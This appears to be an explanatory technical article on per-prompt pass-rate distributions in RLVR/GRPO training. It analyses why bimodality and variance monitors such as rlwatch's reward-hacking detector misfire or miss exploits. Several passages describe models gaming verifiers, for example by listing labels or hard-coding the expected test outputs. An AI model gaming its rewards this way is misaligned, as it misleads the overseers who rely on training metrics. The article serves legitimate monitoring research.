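# When two peaks in per-prompt pass rates are expected under pass/fail rewards

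## What are pass rates, groups and the two peaks?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model receives a prompt, such as a mathematics problem or the specification of a function, and generates an attempt, called a rollout. A program called the verifier checks the rollout and gives it a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. For mathematics, the verifier may compare the final answer with a stored one; for code, it may run tests. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make passing rollouts more probable, and the cycle repeats.

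A prompt's pass rate, p, is the probability that the verifier accepts a fresh rollout on it. During training, p can only be estimated from the share of rollouts that the verifier accepts, out of a few per prompt, often 8 or 16. Across a training set, these shares often gather near zero and near one. For example, Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems, includes the results of 64 attempts at each problem by Llama-3.1-8B. The model failed every attempt on 4.0% of the problems and passed every attempt on 7.2%. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call this distribution "sharply bimodal", although the other 88.8% of the problems lie between these extremes.

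*Reward hacking proxy*, from the documentation of rlwatch, a tool for monitoring training runs, lists two clusters of rewards, one "normal" and one "hacked", among the signs that a model has found a way to game its reward. Prompts piled up at both ends can also be interpreted as a sign of saturation or badly chosen difficulty, which is how *Training Metrics*, from the documentation of verl-omni, a library for training diffusion models, interprets a large share of prompts with identical rewards. Both descriptions can fit the same run. The interpretations differ partly because "the reward distribution" can mean at least four different things, and the two peaks mean something different in each.

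### The advantage in a group of eight

Much of the evidence comes from one training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the trainer samples a group of G rollouts and scores every rollout against the others in its group. The score is the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group.

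Training makes a rollout's text more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. With 0/1 rewards and k of the G rollouts accepted, the group mean is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G, so the calculation depends only on k and G.

If the verifier accepts three of eight rollouts, the mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is √15/8, or about 0.484. Each accepted rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. These advantages sum to zero, as they must in any group. If the verifier had accepted only one rollout, that rollout would have received about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38 each.

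If the verifier rejects all eight or accepts all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every difference from the mean is 0. The standard deviation of such a uniform group is also 0, and the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the standard practice of setting every advantage in the group to zero. Other implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, which also makes every advantage zero. Either way, the reward contributes no gradient from that group, whether the model has mastered the prompt or is hopeless at it. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026) gives an example with groups of four: rewards of 0, 0, 1, 0 early in training give the model something to learn from, but rewards of 1, 1, 1, 1 later on give it nothing, even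 though the mean reward is now perfect.

There is a neater way to see this. Bay and Yearick prove that, for 0/1 rewards, the update from a mixed group (one with at least one accepted and one rejected rollout) equals the group's standard deviation times a difference between two averages. One average is the direction in weight space that makes the accepted rollouts more probable, and the other is the same thing for the rejected rollouts. The multiplier is 0.5 for a four–four split, 0.48 for three accepted, 0.33 for one accepted, and 0 at either end, where there is nothing to contrast. (The proof covers the first step after sampling and sets aside two other parts of GRPO: the clipping of large updates, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.)

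A prompt's pass rate can still change when its group has zero advantage. If the trainer uses a drift penalty, the penalty can still affect that prompt. More importantly, all prompts share the same weights, so an update from another prompt's mixed group can raise or lower the pass rate of a prompt whose own group was uniform. Some trainers also discard uniform groups and sample replacements, which changes what the logs contain.

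Uniform groups arise largely from pass/fail rewards, because eight scores that can each only be 0 or 1 will often all be equal. This would seldom happen in the original GRPO experiments, which scored 64 outputs per question with a learned reward model that returns graded scores.

### Pass@k, sharpening and reward hacking

Pass@k is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one of k rollouts. For independent rollouts it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a prompt with p = 0.05 has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of about 96%. Replacing p with the observed pass rate gives an estimate that is too low on average. The estimator in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) avoids this bias by calculating the probability that k rollouts drawn without replacement from the recorded ones all fail, then subtracting it from 1.

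Sharpening is training that concentrates the model's probability on answers that were already likely. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) defines it as any process that tilts a model toward its higher-confidence responses, which doesn't require a verifier. Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the model's majority-vote answers but not its pass@k, so training may have made existing good answers more likely while adding few new ones.

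Reward hacking requires a difference between what the verifier checks and what the task is meant to test. An accepted error is a response that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task, and an exploit is a repeatable way of producing accepted errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, cite an inductive reasoning task where the model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often listed each example's label instead of inferring the rule, and the verifier accepted these lists because it checked only whether the given labels were correct. In their account, the sign of reward hacking is that average reward rises while performance on the intended task falls.

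Papers use different terms for accepted errors. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) call them "leaks" in *Wrong the Same Way*, Moya and colleagues call them "hacks", and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) calls them "silent false positives".

### Four distributions with one name

The table shows an invented training step with five prompts and eight rollouts per prompt. It can include the pass rates only because the numbers are made up. A real trainer would have only the other columns.

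| Prompt | Pass rate p (hidden) | Rewards of the eight rollouts | Group mean k/G |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0/8 |
| B | 0.20 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0/8 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 | 3/8 |
| D | 0.85 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 8/8 |
| E | 0.97 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 8/8 |

The 40 individual rewards, pooled across prompts, consist of 21 zeros and 19 ones, so their histogram has two bars with nothing between them. The mean, 0.475, determines the relative heights of the bars. Five prompts that each had a pass rate of 0.475 could easily have produced the same histogram.

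The **group means** for the five prompts are 0, 0, 3/8, 1 and 1. When people talk about two peaks, they usually mean this pattern, with two prompts at each end and one in the middle. The mean of a group of eight can have only nine values, from 0/8 to 8/8, which Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, treat as buckets. Only prompt C, the group worked through above, gives the model any reward gradient at this step.

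**Pass rates.** The pass rates in the hidden column are 0.02, 0.20, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.97, which are much more spread out than the group means. Prompts A and B look identical in the log, yet the model would solve B one time in five. A prompt with p = 0.20 gets eight straight rejections about 17% of the time, and one with p = 0.85 gets eight straight acceptances about 27% of the time, so neither B's result nor D's is very unlikely.

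It is easy to slide from group means to pass rates without noticing. Chen and colleagues are careful to separate the two in their definitions, but they then argue that any prompt with a pass rate high enough to yield one success in eight has a pass@256 indistinguishable from 1. That holds if p really is 1/8. A prompt with p = 0.005 will also show a success in eight rollouts about 4% of the time, and its pass@256 is only about 72%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a figure of "per-prompt pass rates" during training, in which GRPO appears to push prompts toward 0 or 1. The outermost bars hold the prompts with no accepted rollouts and those with nothing but accepted rollouts, which makes it a histogram of observed shares too. (The shares may well track the pass rates closely. It depends on how many rollouts stand behind each one.)

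The verifier accepted 19 of the 40 rollouts, but some of those may be wrong. For each prompt, Moya and colleagues define an acceptance probability, which is the pass rate p, and a hacked share q, which is the probability that an accepted response is wrong. The probability of a correct response is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 during training while q rises from 0 to 0.5, the reward on that prompt increases by half, but the rate of correct answers falls from 0.60 to 0.45.

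The table gives no information about q. The eight answers to prompt E could all be correct, or they could all be programs that recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs. The row would be 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 in both cases. There are 2^19 ways, more than half a million, of marking the 19 accepted rollouts as correct or incorrect, and all of them fit the table. A longer run with more prompts would not help, because we wouldn't know whether the extra accepted rollouts were correct either. We would need a judgement of correctness from outside the verifier, such as a person reading the answers or a second set of tests. Real verifiers also sometimes reject valid answers, but those mistakes do not earn reward.

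Even with correctness labels, measuring the make-up of the accepted answers takes some care. Li and colleagues calculate the share of errors among each prompt's accepted answers, then average those shares across prompts. Pooling all accepted answers and taking one overall share can mislead, because if training raises the pass rates of error-prone prompts more than those of other prompts, the pooled share goes up even though no prompt's own mix has changed. In their small test environment, where the model is small enough to compute every response probability exactly, this effect alone added 0.057 to the pooled share.

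"Bimodal" can also describe how pass rates change. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) uses the word for the effect of training on hard prompts that the original model had solved only once in 128 to 256 attempts. Many improved, by a median factor of two to seven depending on the models compared, while a small minority of the prompts that the original model could solve fell to no successes. A single snapshot of group means would not show this split.

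### Surprising compared with what?

Whether two peaks are surprising depends on the distribution one expected. They are unsurprising in single rewards, because the verifier can return only two values. Group means can also fall between 0 and 1. If every prompt had a pass rate of 0.5, all eight rollouts in a group would receive the same reward only about once in 128 groups, and a log full of groups with means of 0 or 1 would need explaining. But training sets mix easy prompts with hard ones, so the expected distribution of group means depends on that mix, on the number of rollouts per prompt, and on how much the model has learned. The pass rates themselves have to be compared with the spread of difficulty at the start of training and with how ordinary training changes that spread.

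A model can have high pass rates on some prompts because it learned to solve them or because it found an exploit that makes the grader accept wrong answers. Interpreting two peaks therefore requires identifying which of the four distributions has them, and then measuring how far it departs from the shape that pass/fail grading, mixed difficulty, small groups and ordinary training would have produced if every accepted answer were correct.

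## Why do tests for two peaks fire on any set of 0/1 rewards?

rlwatch, a small open-source Python monitoring library, tests for two peaks automatically. Its reward-hacking detector makes two checks. The first compares the variance of the rewards with a fixed baseline, taken from the 20 steps after a 50-step warm-up. It issues a warning if the variance exceeds three times the baseline and a critical alert if it exceeds six times. The second collects up to 200 individual rewards in a buffer and applies Hartigan's dip test, a statistical test for more than one peak. It issues a warning if the test's p-value (unrelated to the pass rate p) falls below 0.05.

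The variance check assumes that rewards keep roughly the spread they had in those 20 steps until some rollouts exploit the reward and others don't. The dip test assumes that honest rewards form one cluster, so a second cluster must have a separate cause. Psychologists make a similar inference. In *Good things peak in pairs*, Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013) note that two peaks often come from two processes behind the data, but that no test for two peaks has become the gold standard.

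Neither assumption suits pass/fail rewards. With groups of eight, 25 prompts fill the buffer, which doesn't record which prompt each reward came from. The mean determines the whole histogram, as it did for the 40 pooled rewards in the invented training step. This mean is the share of ones, written s here because p refers to a single prompt. The variance, the skewness and any measure of two-peakedness are functions of s and the sample size, so a test of shape on these rewards adds no information beyond the mean.

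### The dip of a column of zeros and ones

Hartigan and Hartigan (1985), in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*, start from the cumulative distribution F(x), the share of the sample at or below x. For a single-peaked distribution this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between F and whichever single-peaked curve G comes closest to it:

$$D(F) = \min_{G}\ \max_{x}\ |F(x) - G(x)|$$

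For 0/1 rewards, F jumps from 0 to 1 − s at x = 0, stays flat, and jumps by s to reach 1 at x = 1. A single-peaked G can jump only at its peak, so it can match one of these jumps exactly but must be continuous at the other. Where F jumps by h, a continuous curve fits best when it passes through the middle of the jump, missing F by h/2 on each side. G therefore fits best when it matches the larger jump and passes through the middle of the smaller one, so the dip is at least min(s, 1 − s)/2.

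Some G also has to achieve that gap. Suppose s is at most 1/2. Let G jump from 0 to 1 − s at x = 0, climb in a straight line through 1 − s/2 at x = 1, reach 1 at x = 2 and stay there. Its slope never increases after x = 0, so it has a single peak, and it is never more than s/2 from F. The mirror image works for s above 1/2. Hence

$$D = \frac{\min(s,\,1-s)}{2}$$

The lower bound is a special case of a result in MIT's *Unimodality and the Dip Statistic; Handout I* (2015), which proves that the dip of any sample is at least half the share held by the second most common value. The handout also proves that no dip can exceed 1/4. Mächler points out in *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations* that equal numbers of zeros and ones reach this maximum. So a model that passes half its attempts produces the most two-peaked data possible by this measure. Even four attempts can be enough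 for the test to fire, since the first example for the test in its R software manual, *Package {diptest}* (Maechler and Ringach, 2025), uses only the values 0, 0, 1 and 1 and gives a p-value of 0.

*Comparison of scores for bimodality of gene expression distributions and genome-wide evaluation* gives the dip's 5% critical value as 0.037 for a sample of 200, the size of a full buffer. A formula in MIT's *Dip Handout II* (2015), fitted to larger samples, gives 0.0369. The dip exceeds 0.037 when min(s, 1−s) exceeds 0.074, which takes at least 15 ones and 15 zeros. So the warning fires whenever the verifier has accepted between 15 and 185 of the 200 rollouts (7.5% to 92.5%).

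Collecting more rewards widens the range of acceptance shares at which the test fires. The dip of 0/1 data depends only on s, while the critical value falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size. The MIT formula gives a critical value of about 0.017 for 1,000 rewards, so an acceptance share of 3.4% is enough to make the test fire. For 5,000 rewards, about 1.5% is enough. A stricter significance level doesn't help much. rlwatch suggests 0.01 or 0.001 for users who want fewer false positives, but even at 0.001 the formula gives a critical value of about 0.050 for 200 rewards, and the test would still fire for any acceptance share between about 10% and 90%.

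The dip test rejects 0/1 rewards because they violate its null hypothesis, not because the test is faulty. The null hypothesis is that the data come from a single-peaked distribution, which by definition can have at most one individual value with nonzero probability. A reward that is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1 has two such values, so the null hypothesis is always false for it. The p-values also assume continuous data. According to MIT's *Comments on the Unadjusted Dip Test Quantile Table* (2012), Maechler simulated just over a million samples at each listed size, all from the continuous uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. A sample of 200 pass/fail rewards consists almost entirely of ties, which practically never occur in 200 draws from that distribution.

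Ties also cause false positives when the test is run on group means. Suppose every prompt has a pass rate of exactly 0.5 and the trainer samples groups of eight. The histogram of group means then has a single peak, with about 27% of groups at 4/8, about 22% at each of 3/8 and 5/8, and fewer further out. But because the second most common value holds 22% of the sample, the dip is at least 0.11, three times the critical value for 200 groups. A verifier that gives partial credit in quarters can cause the same problem.

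(The monitor uses the real dip test only if the user has installed a separate package. Otherwise it falls back on an approximation, which its documentation calls unreliable for borderline cases but good enough for strongly bimodal ones. Zeros and ones are hardly a borderline case.)

### The bimodality coefficient is always 1

Another common measure, the bimodality coefficient, is a ratio of two quantities that describe a distribution's shape:

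$$BC = \frac{\text{skewness}^2 + 1}{\text{kurtosis}}$$

The bimodality coefficient is calculated from a distribution's skewness and kurtosis. Skewness measures how lopsided the distribution is, and kurtosis measures how much of its spread comes from values far from the mean. The coefficient lies between 0 and 1. Analysts usually take a value above 5/9, or about 0.555, as a hint of two or more peaks, because a uniform distribution has a coefficient of 5/9, as *The Affective Ising Model* notes.

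For 0/1 rewards, write v for the variance, s(1−s). The squared skewness works out as

$$\frac{(1-2s)^2}{s(1-s)} = \frac{1}{v} - 4$$

and the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean divided by v², works out as

$$\frac{s(1-s)^4 + (1-s)s^4}{v^2} = \frac{1}{v} - 3$$

Adding 1 to the squared skewness gives 1/v − 3, which equals the kurtosis, so the coefficient is exactly 1 for every s strictly between 0 and 1. Any other two reward values, such as −1 and +1, also give a coefficient of 1, because shifting and stretching the scale changes neither the squared skewness nor the kurtosis.

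The bimodality coefficient is even less useful here than the dip. The dip stays low when nearly all the rewards are equal, but the coefficient reaches its maximum of 1 even when only one rollout in 10,000 is accepted. Some researchers apply a small-sample correction, such as the one in *KitBase Expanded*, a study of rice mutants. For 200 rewards split evenly between 0 and 1, the correction lowers the coefficient to about 0.96, still far above the threshold of 0.555.

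Here are the three statistics for a buffer of 200 rewards:

| Accepted out of 200 | Mean reward s | Variance s(1−s) | Dip | Bimodality coefficient | Dip warning at 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.005 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.025 | 1 | no |
| 15 | 0.075 | 0.0694 | 0.0375 | 1 | yes |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.2100 | 0.150 | 1 | yes |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.2500 | 0.250 | 1 | yes |
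| 185 | 0.925 | 0.0694 | 0.0375 | 1 | yes |
| 190 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.025 | 1 | no |

### Learning alone can set off the variance alarm

The variance alarm can fire when training simply succeeds, though it doesn't fire on every set of 0/1 rewards. Suppose a model passes 5% of its attempts during the baseline steps, and training then raises its pass rate to 50%. The variance rises from 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, about 5.3 times the baseline. The warning fires well before that, when the pass rate exceeds about 17%. A model that starts at 4% also triggers the critical alert when its pass rate reaches 36%.

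The variance of a 0/1 reward can never exceed 0.25, so whether the alarm can fire depends on the acceptance share at the start of the run. The variance can triple only if it starts below 0.083, which means a share under about 9% or over about 91%. Hard training sets, where the model has the most to learn, are therefore the most likely to produce false alarms. If the share starts at 30%, the variance starts at 0.21 and can grow by at most a fifth, so no exploit could trigger the alarm.

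When acceptance shares are very low, chance alone can set off the alarm. If each of 128 rollouts in a step independently has a 1% chance of passing, the baseline variance is about 0.01, and any step with four accepted rollouts has more than three times that variance. This would happen in about 4% of steps even if the model never changed. rlwatch's tuning advice for sparse 0/1 rewards is to raise the multiplier, because any variation between steps can look like a fivefold change. Raising it removes false alarms but also shrinks the range of baseline shares from which the alarm can fire. With a multiplier of six, the baseline share must be under about 4.4% or over about 95.6%.

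Suppose the verifier accepts 40% of rollouts, all of them correct, and the model then finds an exploit that works on nearly every prompt, which raises the accepted share to 98%. The variance falls from 0.24 to about 0.02, so the variance check never fires. The dip test fires as soon as the warm-up ends, while every accepted answer is still correct, and stops firing once the exploit has taken over, because the dip is then only 0.01.

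rlwatch's *Reward mean drift* describes a companion detector meant for gaming that doesn't change the variance. It warns when the mean reward moves in the same direction for a set number of steps and by more than a set amount. This would catch an exploit that spread gradually, but the mean reward also rises steadily in successful training.

The pooled variance of 0/1 rewards adds no information beyond their mean. Grouping the rewards by prompt is more informative, because the total variance can then be split into a part within prompts and a part between them.

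### Reward models and continuous scores

Tests for two peaks make more sense for graded scores. A reward model, a neural network trained to score responses, can return almost any number, so a sample of its scores could have one peak or several, and nobody knows which in advance. The rlwatch documentation recommends regularising the reward model or capping rewards when the alarm fires. This suggests that its developer had such scores in mind, since a 0/1 reward is already capped.

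On continuous data, the dip test is, if anything, conservative. Hartigan and Hartigan chose the uniform distribution as their reference because, in large samples, it is the single-peaked distribution hardest to tell apart from one with several peaks. In one of their examples, Maechler and Ringach draw 50 values from each of two normal distributions whose means are three standard deviations apart. The combined distribution has two peaks, but the test usually finds no significant evidence of them. A rejection on continuous data is therefore informative, unlike a rejection on rewards such as 0, 0, 1, 1.

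Even so, two clusters of scores don't necessarily indicate a problem. Faria and Smith (2025) examined how reward-model scores are distributed in *Sample, Don't Search*, a paper about choosing better responses without retraining the model. They picked nine random prompts from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. For each prompt, they generated 1,024 independent responses with Tülu3-8B-SFT, an open model trained on example responses, and scored them with the matching reward model, Tülu3-8B-RM. They then fitted a mixture of two normal distributions to each prompt's scores. They report two clusters with different means and spreads, and the same pattern with all three reward models they used.

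Nobody had trained the response model against these scores, so it could not have learned to exploit them. Faria and Smith suspect that the clusters come from how such reward models are trained. The Bradley–Terry method trains the reward model on pairs of responses to score the preferred one higher, which may push the scores into a "preferred" group and a "non-preferred" group. They did not test this explanation. The two groups might also be right and wrong answers, in which case the reward model was separating them correctly.

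This is fairly thin evidence about how common two clusters are. The histograms cover nine prompts from one dataset, and Faria and Smith don't report a dip test or compare the two-part fit with a single normal distribution. A mixture of two normal distributions can also have just one peak if they overlap enough. The clusters are within individual prompts, and pooling scores from many prompts, as the monitor's buffer does, could blur them or create new ones. But a few clear cases are enough to undermine the inference from two clusters to an exploit. Someone who sees two clusters in a training run would first want to know whether the same reward model produced them on the same prompts before training.

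## How much of the pile-up comes from small groups and mixed difficulty?

With pass/fail rewards, a group mean of 0 or 1 can occur because the prompt's pass rate is close to that value. It can also occur by chance, as it did for prompts B and D in the invented training step, and this is more common in smaller groups.

For one prompt with pass rate p and G independent rollouts, the verifier accepts all of them with probability p^G and rejects all of them with probability (1−p)^G. So

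$$P(\text{uniform group}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The last row of this table averages the formula over prompts whose pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Pass rate p | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96.1% | 92.2% | 85.1% | 72.4% |
| 0.1 | 82.0% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% |
| 0.9 | 82.0% | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
| Evenly spread | 66.7% | 40.0% | 22.2% | 11.8% |

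Increasing the group size makes uniform groups much less common for prompts with pass rates near 0.5, but has little effect when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1. Going from four rollouts to eight almost eliminates uniform groups at p = 0.5, while a prompt that the model solves one time in fifty still gives a uniform group 85% of the time with eight rollouts.

### Why the average pass rate is misleading

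Putting a training set's average pass rate into the formula underestimates the share of uniform groups when prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The average is 0.5, for which the formula gives under 1% uniform groups at G = 8. But each prompt has a 43% chance of producing a uniform group, so the expected share is 43%.

The cause is the shape of the formula, which is high at both ends and low in the middle. Its second derivative, G(G−1)[p^(G−2) + (1−p)^(G−2)], is never negative, so the formula is convex in p. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to prove that prompts of unequal difficulty never give fewer uniform groups than their average pass rate predicts.

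For groups of two, the gap is easy to calculate exactly. Writing p̄ for the average pass rate,

$$\text{uniform share} = \bar p^2 + (1-\bar p)^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p)$$

so the variance of the pass rates adds twice its own size to the uniform share. For larger groups, Nie and colleagues derive a minimum gap, which is also proportional to the variance, but it gets loose quickly. In the example with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, it guarantees only 15% uniform groups of eight, against the true 43%.

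Bay and Yearick tested the formula on Big-Math, where each problem has 64 recorded attempts. They applied it to each problem's observed pass rate and averaged the results. The predicted share of uniform groups was 59% at G = 4, 44% at G = 8 and 32% at G = 16. When they drew groups directly from the recorded attempts, the shares were 59%, 43% and 30%.

The small excess is Jensen's inequality again. An observed share is a noisy estimate of the pass rate, the noise makes the estimates more spread out than the pass rates, and a convex formula turns extra spread into a higher average. At G = 64 the excess is no longer small: the formula gives 17%, but only 11.2% of the problems had 64 identical results. (Bay and Yearick treat that 11.2% as a floor that more sampling could never lower. This is a bit too strong, because a problem with a pass rate of 1% fails 64 times in a row about half the time.)

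### Small groups cannot create a second peak

Small groups explain a large number of uniform groups, but that isn't the same as explaining the two peaks.

Take the evenly spread pass rates in the last row of the table. The expected share of groups with exactly k acceptances is

$$\int_0^1 \binom{G}{k} p^k (1-p)^{G-k}\,dp = \frac{1}{G+1}$$

for every k from 0 to G. With two rollouts per prompt, a third of the groups are all-fail, a third are mixed and a third are all-pass. Two thirds of the groups are uniform and the histogram is completely flat. With eight rollouts, it has nine equal bars.

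If the density of pass rates has a single peak, the expected histogram of group means also has a single peak, whatever the group size. Densities that only rise, only fall, or stay flat also count as single-peaked here.

The proof adapts an argument that Yu (2011), in *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures*, applies to other families of distributions and credits to the mathematician Samuel Karlin. Let f(p) be the density of pass rates, b(k, p) the binomial probability of k acceptances, and h(k) the expected share of groups with k acceptances, which is the integral of b(k, p)f(p) over p. The idea is to compare h with a horizontal line at an arbitrary height c. Because b(k, p) integrates to 1/(G+1), as in the flat case,

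$$h(k) - c = \int_0^1 b(k,p)\,\big[f(p) - (G+1)c\big]\,dp$$

Since f has one peak, the bracket changes sign at most twice as p goes from 0 to 1. If it changes twice, it goes from negative to positive and back to negative.

The binomial probabilities have the variation-diminishing property. Averaging a function against them cannot increase its number of sign changes, and if the number stays the same, the signs keep their order. So h(k) − c also changes sign at most twice, and if it changes twice, it goes from negative to positive to negative.

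Suppose h had two peaks. There would be a dip between them, and we could choose c above the bottom of the dip but below both peaks. Then h(k) − c would go from positive to negative to positive, which we ruled out in the previous step. So h has only one peak.

The variation-diminishing property holds for any totally positive kernel. This means that if we tabulate b(k, p) for increasing values of k and p, no square block taken from the table has a negative determinant. For two-by-two blocks, the condition is just that a higher count of acceptances favours higher pass rates over lower ones. To check the condition for blocks of every size, rewrite the binomial probability as

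$$b(k,p) = \binom{G}{k}\,(1-p)^G\,e^{k\theta}, \qquad \theta = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The two factors in front are positive, and each depends on only one of the variables, so they cannot change the sign of a determinant. The remaining factor, an exponential of a product, is a standard example of a totally positive kernel, given for instance in *The classification of term structure shapes in the two-factor Vasicek model* (2019). A weaker condition, that the determinants merely have consistent signs, would not be enough. Derbazi (2025) shows in *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* that some kernels of this kind can turn a sequence with one peak into one with two peaks or none.

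The result describes the expected histogram, and real histograms vary around it. With 90 prompts, groups of eight and evenly spread pass rates, each bar should hold 10 prompts on average, but bars of 7 or 13 would be unremarkable. The result also assumes that rollouts are independent once the pass rate is fixed. If a test server crashed and the verifier rejected all eight rollouts of a group, the failure could add a peak at zero unrelated to the prompts.

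Small groups can hide a second peak in the true pass rates. Suppose half the prompts have a true pass rate of 0.3 and the other half 0.7. With groups of four, the histogram of observed pass rates has a single peak at 2/4. With groups of eight, it has two slight peaks, at 2/8 and 6/8.

So if the histogram of group means has two peaks, and neither chance nor shared failures produced them, the pass rates themselves have at least two peaks. This can happen without two kinds of prompt. Suppose prompt difficulty, measured in log-odds (the θ in the formula above), follows a single bell curve centred at p = 0.5. If the standard deviation is below about 1.4, the pass rates have one peak, in the middle. If it is 2, they have two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98, because converting log-odds to pass rates squeezes the very hard prompts together near 0 and the very easy ones near 1.

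### Recovering the spread of pass rates

Estimating the spread of pass rates means removing the sampling noise from the group means. The variance of the group means has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(k/G) = \mathrm{Var}(p) + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(1-p)]}{G}$$

The second part is noise. When the true pass rates are evenly spread between 0 and 1, their variance is 1/12, but with groups of two the variance of the group means is 1/6, twice as much.

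Ignoring the sampling noise in group means can produce an estimate with two peaks when the true pass rates have none. The usual model for pass rates is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1)(1−p)^(β−1). The density rises without limit towards p = 0 if α is below 1 and towards p = 1 if β is below 1, so it is U-shaped when both are. (Derbazi gives the symmetric U as a classic example of two peaks, but prints the condition as α > 1, which would make it a hump.) Suppose the true pass rates follow Beta(1, 1), which is flat, and someone fits a beta distribution by matching the mean and variance of the group means. Groups of two give Beta(0.25, 0.25), a steep U, and groups of eight give Beta(0.7, 0.7), which is still a U. The fit creates the second peak in these estimates, since small groups cannot add one to the histogram.

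The remedy is to fit the counts instead of the shares. If pass rates follow a beta distribution, the number of acceptances in a group follows a beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{G}{k}\,\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;G-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

Here B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The fitted α and β are the values that make the observed counts most probable. The model includes the binomial noise, so that noise no longer inflates the spread. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) recommend this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* for predicting the results of many attempts from a few. It also works when some prompts have more attempts than others.

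Kazdan and colleagues were mainly criticizing an earlier method from *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with their paper. A beta distribution is hard to fit directly to observed shares of successes when some prompts have none, because its density at exactly 0 is usually either zero or infinite. Schaeffer and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting the shares into bins and fitting the number of prompts in each bin. Kazdan and colleagues tested that approach by drawing 10,000 pass rates from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 and simulating 100 attempts at each. The binned fit put far too much weight near zero, while the beta-binomial fit was much closer to flat.

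Fitted distributions are not always U-shaped. Levi (2024), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, fitted a beta model to results from several language models on hard coding and mathematics problems. When the fits are converted from failure rates to pass rates, α is typically about 0.35 and β is between 2 and 20. Distributions with these values pile up only at zero, so by the single-peak result no group size would produce a second peak.

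### What a handful of rollouts cannot reveal

The beta distribution is an assumption, and small groups can test only part of it. The expected share of groups with k acceptances is the average of a degree-G polynomial in p, so it depends only on the first G moments of the pass rates (the averages of p, p², ..., p^G). Two distributions with the same first G moments have identical expected histograms, so collecting more prompts won't distinguish them.

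Here are three distributions that groups of two cannot tell apart:

| Distribution of pass rates | All-fail, mixed, all-pass at G = 2 | Uniform groups at G = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 40% |
| Half near 0.21, half near 0.79 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 39% |
| One sixth at 0, two thirds at 0.5, one sixth at 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 42% |

One is flat, one has two clusters and one has three. Even groups of four barely separate them.

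*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) quantifies this limit. It measures error as the average distance pass rates would have to move to turn the estimated distribution into the true one. Every method has an average error above 1/(4G) on some distributions, even with unlimited prompts. That bound is about 0.03 for groups of eight and 0.125 for groups of two. The raw histogram of group means does worse, with an error that shrinks only like 1/√G.

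Their own method estimates the moments and then looks for a distribution that matches them. It computes the chance that m rollouts drawn from a prompt's group all passed, then averages this over prompts to get an unbiased estimate of the average of p^m. With enough prompts, the method's error shrinks like 1/G, the best possible rate.

Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) show in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* that maximum likelihood reaches the same rate without assuming a beta or any other family, provided that G is small compared with the number of prompts. They warn that many different distributions can fit the counts equally well. They trace this estimation problem to F. M. Lord's work on psychological tests in the 1960s, where each person answered a few questions and the aim was to learn the distribution of ability across the population, including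 whether it had several peaks.

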